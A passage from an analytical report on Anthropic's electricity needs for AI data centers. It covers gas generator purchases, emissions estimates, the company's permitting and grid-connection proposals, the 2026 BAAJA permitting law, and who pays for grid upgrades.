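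In Anthropic's July report, inference uses at least as much power as training, but Parekh writes that the company projected its 2026 training costs at more than twice its spending on inference. If power is divided in the same way as spending, more than 10 GW of a 15 GW total would go to training. That would be enough for a 5 GW training run and another 5 GW for the experiments, smaller models and data generation that the July calculation left out. Anthropic is not typical of the industry, however, as cloud companies that mainly serve customers use far more of their capacity for inference.

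### Gas, coal and emissions

In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was buying 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators for $3.4 billion, or $2 a watt. Hong reports that the seller, OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, had ordered them from Caterpillar, and that Anthropic took over the orders along with the staff and contracts needed to install them. The generators should be available within two years. This is the largest direct purchase of generating equipment by an AI company, and the generators would be more than enough to run New Carlisle at its present size.

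On-site generation lets a developer open a data center before the grid can supply it. But Anthropic warns investors in its filing that data centers will compete for the same gas and pipeline capacity, and that turbines, transformers and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain.

Better Data Center Project, a group that studies how data centers get their power, estimated the emissions from the capacity it had matched to sites. About a quarter of the power, 2.5 GW, would come from on-site gas, four-fifths of it from simple turbines and engines that are less efficient than modern gas plants. Including grid power, gas would supply 87 percent of Anthropic's American power in 2028 and coal 11 percent. Emissions would be 17 to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, with a central estimate of 32 million, slightly more than all of California's power plants emitted in 2024. The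 central estimate is about what 9.6 GW would produce at 80 percent average use, so it leaves out contracted capacity with no known site.

These results depend on an assumption about marginal generation, the power plants that produce more when demand rises. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually run as much as they can already, so a new data center mostly causes gas and coal plants to burn more fuel. The project found no commitment by Anthropic to new renewable power in the United States, so it attributed none of the grid's wind or solar power to the company. This gives about 1,050 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with a national average of 767. Applying the average rate to all of the power would lower the central estimate from 32 million to about 23 million tons. The true figure under average accounting would be somewhat higher, because on-site gas plants emit the same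 amount under either method.

Marginal accounting is the better way to estimate what difference Anthropic's demand makes in 2028, but it is a poor basis for comparing Anthropic with other companies. The project compared its estimate with the emissions that Google, Microsoft and Meta reported for 2025, about 33 million tons in total. Those companies used grid averages, so part of the apparent difference comes from the method. The assumption behind marginal accounting also becomes less accurate over time, because sustained demand leads utilities to build new plants, and emissions then depend on what they build. For now, that is largely gas. The project counted 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants under development for the American grid and another 177 GW of gas plants planned for data centers' own use.

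## The permitting and grid proposals and what became of them

### Why approvals had to come by 2026

Anthropic argued for faster permits based on its construction schedule. Under that schedule, a data center for 2028 takes 18 to 24 months to build, so it needs its approvals by 2026. In July 2025, many of those approvals typically took longer than the time left.

A large AI site can involve three construction projects: the data center, the power plants that supply it and the transmission lines between them. Anthropic estimated how long the approvals for each take. Developers need land-use and environmental permits, which can come from federal, state and local governments. State and local zoning can take years and is one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. Before approving a project, a federal agency must also study its environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy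 Act (NEPA), which can take years. New transmission lines need the consent of state utility commissions and have taken more than 10 years on average since 2005. Interconnection, the process of joining a power plant or a large customer to the grid, takes 4 to 6 years for a power plant.

*Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a study of a permitting bill that has since become law, also gives 10 years as the average for an interstate high-voltage line. The most detailed kind of NEPA review has taken a median of 34 months for transmission lines since 2010, compared with 15 months for pipelines. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 GW of power plants and storage were waiting for grid connections, although developers will never build some of them.

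The deadline is less strict for interconnection than for permits because developers can build while they wait for a connection, as Anthropic acknowledged, and can open part of a site early with on-site generation. The 4 to 6 years is also the wait for a power plant to connect to the grid, and a data center that joins as a customer goes through a separate process. Besides permits, slow equipment deliveries caused delays, with American manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers taking about three years to fill orders.

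Anthropic set target dates for projects on federal land. It said they were not forecasts and assumed that the government would adopt its proposals.

| Project | Main reviews and permits complete | Construction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | June 2026 | early 2028 |
| Transmission line | June 2026 | early 2028 |
| Solar farm and batteries | June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Gas plant | late 2026 | late 2028 |
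| Geothermal plant | late 2027 | late 2028 |

Even on this schedule, the gas and geothermal plants would open months after the data center, and the dates for the gas plants don't include the wait for turbines. For most of 2028, the data center would have to run on solar power, batteries and any spare power from the existing grid.

### The comparison with China

Anthropic wrote that construction permits in China typically take three to six months, and that the country added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. It attributed the speed to laxer standards and a political system that rewards officials for pushing priority projects through, but did not want the United States to copy that system.

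The 400 GW is capacity, most of it solar and wind. Anthropic took the number from a paper on China's record additions of both. Over a year, a solar farm's output averages perhaps 15 to 25 percent of its capacity and a wind farm's 25 to 40 percent, so the new plants might supply around 100 GW on average. Comparing output instead of capacity changes the ten-to-one ratio less, because most new American capacity was also solar.

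The comparison with China is weaker as evidence about AI or about permits. China's new plants supply an economy that uses more than twice as much electricity as the American one, and little of their output goes to data centers. American demand had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, so utilities had little reason to build even if they could get permits quickly. The gap between the two countries therefore reflects differences in both demand and rules.

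### Data centers on federal land

Local zoning determines whether a developer may build a data center on private land, but it generally does not apply to federal land. Anthropic proposed that the Defense and Energy Departments lease sites in the western states to AI companies. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the West's public land, could lease nearby sites for power plants. Each lease is a federal decision and so requires a NEPA review. Anthropic considered this worthwhile because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little influence over local ones.

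Residents near a federal site would lose their main means of stopping or changing a project. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide for opponents of data centers, lists the powers that local governments can use, including moratoriums, conditional permits, noise limits and protections for water supplies. Without these powers, residents would have to rely largely on the NEPA process, which Anthropic also wanted to shorten. Anthropic proposed choosing sites where construction would have little effect on nearby communities.

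Public opinion has made this policy harder to defend. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Some states have sided with local governments. Florida's 2026 data center law preserves local authority over planning and land use, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*.

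The federal government was already moving toward Anthropic's proposal. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites for AI data centers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, President Trump replaced that order on July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14318, which also promotes construction on federal land. The same week, the Energy Department named sites in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, ahead of Anthropic's target of December 2025 for choosing sites. But only the Idaho site is in the West, where Anthropic expected to find public land for power plants.

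Trump issued the order together with the AI Action Plan, probably too soon after Anthropic's report for it to have influenced either. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March letter. The letter and the plan agree on much, but the White House had received more than 10,000 submissions, so the agreement does not show that Anthropic's was decisive.

Companies might still choose not to build on the named sites. The law firm Pillsbury warned investors that a later administration might challenge the contracts, permits and land-use arrangements. Developers have also found room for gigawatt sites elsewhere, since none of the four campuses likely to be the largest at some point between now and mid-2028 is on federal land.

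### Faster environmental reviews

Anthropic's main idea for NEPA was a programmatic review, a single study of the general effects of data centers that agencies would complete before anyone chose a site. Each site's review could then rely on that study and cover only what was new. The Bureau of Land Management had already done this for solar power on more than 30 million acres. The method saves less time for effects that depend on location, such as those on water, air quality and endangered species.

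Anthropic also wanted more categorical exclusions, which exempt a type of project from detailed review because it normally has no significant effect on the environment. A 2023 law lets one agency adopt another's exclusions. Anthropic suggested, for example, that the Bureau of Land Management adopt an Air Force exclusion and use it for geothermal projects similar to those that had already passed a review. It also proposed that Congress exempt data centers on federal sites from NEPA altogether.

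These changes would help some projects much more than others. Transmission lines across public land usually need a NEPA review, but a data center on private land needs one only if it requires a federal permit or federal money.

Much of the streamlining came before Anthropic's report. The 2023 law set page limits and deadlines for reviews, and a 2025 law let developers opt in to a faster process, according to Power Magazine. In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to decide what a review must cover. The July order then directed agencies to identify or create categorical exclusions for data centers, much as Anthropic had proposed.

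### Federal approval of power lines

American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage transmission lines in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. State regulators usually decide whether a line can go ahead, even when it crosses several states. Anthropic wanted the Energy Department, rather than state regulators, to approve short lines for AI sites under Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

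Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 lets the Department of Energy join a private developer in building a transmission line. Under sovereign immunity, states cannot regulate federal projects unless Congress allows it, and the department concluded in 2016 that Congress had not done so in the act. A line built this way would therefore need the department's approval but not the state's. Anthropic had in mind lines of a few dozen miles within one state, paid for by AI developers rather than other electricity customers.

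The department reached its 2016 conclusion while considering a line of about 700 miles from Oklahoma to Tennessee. It joined the project but faced strong opposition in Arkansas and left in 2018. The developer never built the line. A shorter line would cross fewer people's land, but states would have the same reason to object to losing control.

Section 1222 also applies only in states served by either of two federal power agencies, the Western Area and Southwestern Power Administrations. None of the Energy Department's four sites is in such a state. For lines to those sites, the department would have to use a similar authority in the 2021 infrastructure law, which Anthropic named as an alternative.

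### Connecting to the grid

Anthropic wanted to cut the time it takes to connect a power plant to the grid from 4–6 years to 2–3. A plant that applied in mid-2025 would then connect between mid-2027 and mid-2028, instead of between 2029 and 2031.

An applicant for a grid connection first waits in a queue. Engineers then test whether the new connection would make the grid less reliable, and the utility builds any upgrades the grid needs. Anthropic suggested that utilities study projects in batches, automate more of the tests and auction places in the queue. Utilities could also make better use of the existing grid by connecting large customers sooner if those customers agreed to use less power on days of peak demand. Anthropic also suggested giving AI projects priority in the queue, which mainly moves the delay to other applicants.

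If these measures failed, Anthropic thought the government could compel utilities to connect AI sites. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize orders for goods and services needed for national defense, and Anthropic argued that interconnection is such a service. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a "sudden increase" in demand. Under Anthropic's proposal, the secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days.

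The obvious weakness of the 202(c) argument is that an increase companies forecast three years ahead is hard to call sudden. Renewal is less of an obstacle. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used 202(c) to keep old power plants open, including a coal plant in Michigan, and has renewed its orders when they expired. But ordering a plant to keep running is much easier than ordering a utility to connect gigawatts of new equipment, and neither law can supply transformers that haven't been built.

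The government has instead tried to change the rules for large customers. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to write national rules for connecting them. In December FERC ordered PJM, the largest American grid operator, to write rules for data centers built beside power plants. Tiber Creek Group (2026) describes the wider trend as "bring your own generation" and quotes Wright telling developers that if there is no power available, "you got to bring the energy with you".

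A House committee heard that connecting a new facility to the grid can still take five to ten years, according to JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. The DATA Act would let companies build private, off-grid power systems without federal utility regulation, but they would need state and local permits.

### Measures for the rest of the country

Anthropic proposed a longer list of measures to help smaller data centers and power plants nationwide. It wanted faster permits for gas, nuclear and geothermal plants, including a single NEPA review for geothermal projects on public land that currently need two. It estimated that conventional geothermal plants could supply roughly 40 GW, mostly in the West. To ease shortages of transformers, circuit breakers and turbines, it proposed that the government promise to buy them whenever prices fell below a set level.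 This would create a reserve and give manufacturers more confidence to expand. The same manufacturers would get loan guarantees, and transmission developers would get more loans from $5.75 billion in existing federal credit lines. Anthropic also asked for more support for apprenticeships, especially those for electricians, and a national goal of at least 2,000 miles of new transmission lines a year.

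### The permitting law of December 2026

The broadest change came from Congress, although Anthropic had argued that the executive branch could do most of what it proposed without legislation. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it on November 19 and the House on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3.

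Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026) reports that the law limits lawsuits over permits, as well as the length and scope of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act. The law also protects permits that agencies have already issued and gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporter's summary of the original bill, also lists changes to interconnection and faster permits for geothermal projects on federal land. These provisions overlap with Anthropic's proposals, but business groups, unions and the energy industry had campaigned for permitting reform for years, and the accounts of the law do not credit Anthropic.

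Critics say the law weakens environmental protection and reduces the role of Native American tribes in reviews of historic sites. Heatmap reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Heatmap concluded that the bill would help data centers but was not purely a benefit to them. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even environmental groups that fought the bill called its transmission reforms vital to American climate goals.

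The act came late for Anthropic's 2028 schedule. Trump signed it almost six months after June 2026, Anthropic's target for finishing NEPA reviews of data centers, and agencies still have to implement the new rules. A data center that received its last permit in mid-2027 would open between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029.

The law could matter more for the 2030s. King and colleagues modeled the bill as the senators introduced it and projected that construction of transmission lines between regions would nearly triple from its recent pace. They also projected that between 17 and 249 GW of additional clean power would be in operation by 2040, depending on costs, demand and other policies.

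### Whether power is the main obstacle

In December 2025 Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The economics of AI support this view, because a gigawatt of AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars, most of it for chips, while the gas generators that Anthropic bought in 2026 cost about $2 billion per gigawatt. A company can pay far more than usual for electricity if it would otherwise have to leave its chips idle or its customers unserved.

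This is a good argument that slow permits will not stop the AI buildout, but they may change its form. Companies that cannot wait for the grid mostly turn to gas, and Anthropic doubted that anyone could put 5 GW of generation beside a single data center by 2028. Slow approvals may therefore do more to raise the cost and emissions of AI, and to spread it over more sites, than to reduce how much is built.

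Investors may constrain the grid more than permits do. According to an essay in Heatmap, companies will not build power plants, however quickly they are approved, unless they expect a sufficient return. NRG, a large independent power producer, wants a pre-tax return of 12 to 15 percent a year on a new plant. Con Edison's regulated return on its grid investments in New York is 8.6 percent on the same basis. The essay proposes that more states let regulated utilities build plants and recover the cost from customers. Financing would cost less, but customers would bear more of the risk that demand from AI never arrives.

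### Who pays

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills because utilities may spread the cost of new lines and substations among all their customers, and because the extra demand can push up the price of power. Neither effect is inevitable. The Heatmap essay cites a Lawrence Berkeley study which found that prices fell as demand grew between 2019 and 2024 in states including Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota. New customers can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of a grid, if they pay for the additions they need.

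In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that would otherwise fall on consumers. It also said it would work to bring new generation online to match its needs. Where that generation was not yet running, it would estimate how much its demand had raised prices and cover the increase. The promise about prices is harder to check, because many things affect power prices and Anthropic did not say how it would separate the effect of its own demand from the rest.

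The pledge is also weaker for much of the computing that Anthropic rents. It covers data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For capacity leased in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is probably one of these existing data centers.

The White House was negotiating a similar agreement with large technology companies. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reports that a draft asked them to pay for their electrical infrastructure, sign long-term power contracts and accept rates that would not raise household prices nearby. The administration later promoted the agreement as its Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In a bill summary, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee dismissed such commitments as "just a promise" and asked how companies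 would pay.

A House bill would make state regulators consider charging data centers of 100 MW or more the full cost of upgrades, but states could refuse, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Florida's 2026 law goes further by requiring utility regulators to ensure that each large customer pays its full cost of service.

BAAJA makes this a federal matter. King and colleagues write that the original bill prohibited utilities from charging other customers for data center costs. They projected that the whole bill, partly because of this prohibition, would save the average household $50 to $78 a year on electricity by 2040. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Federal agencies now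 have to turn these provisions into rules, and Geman expects new lobbying over how much data centers pay.
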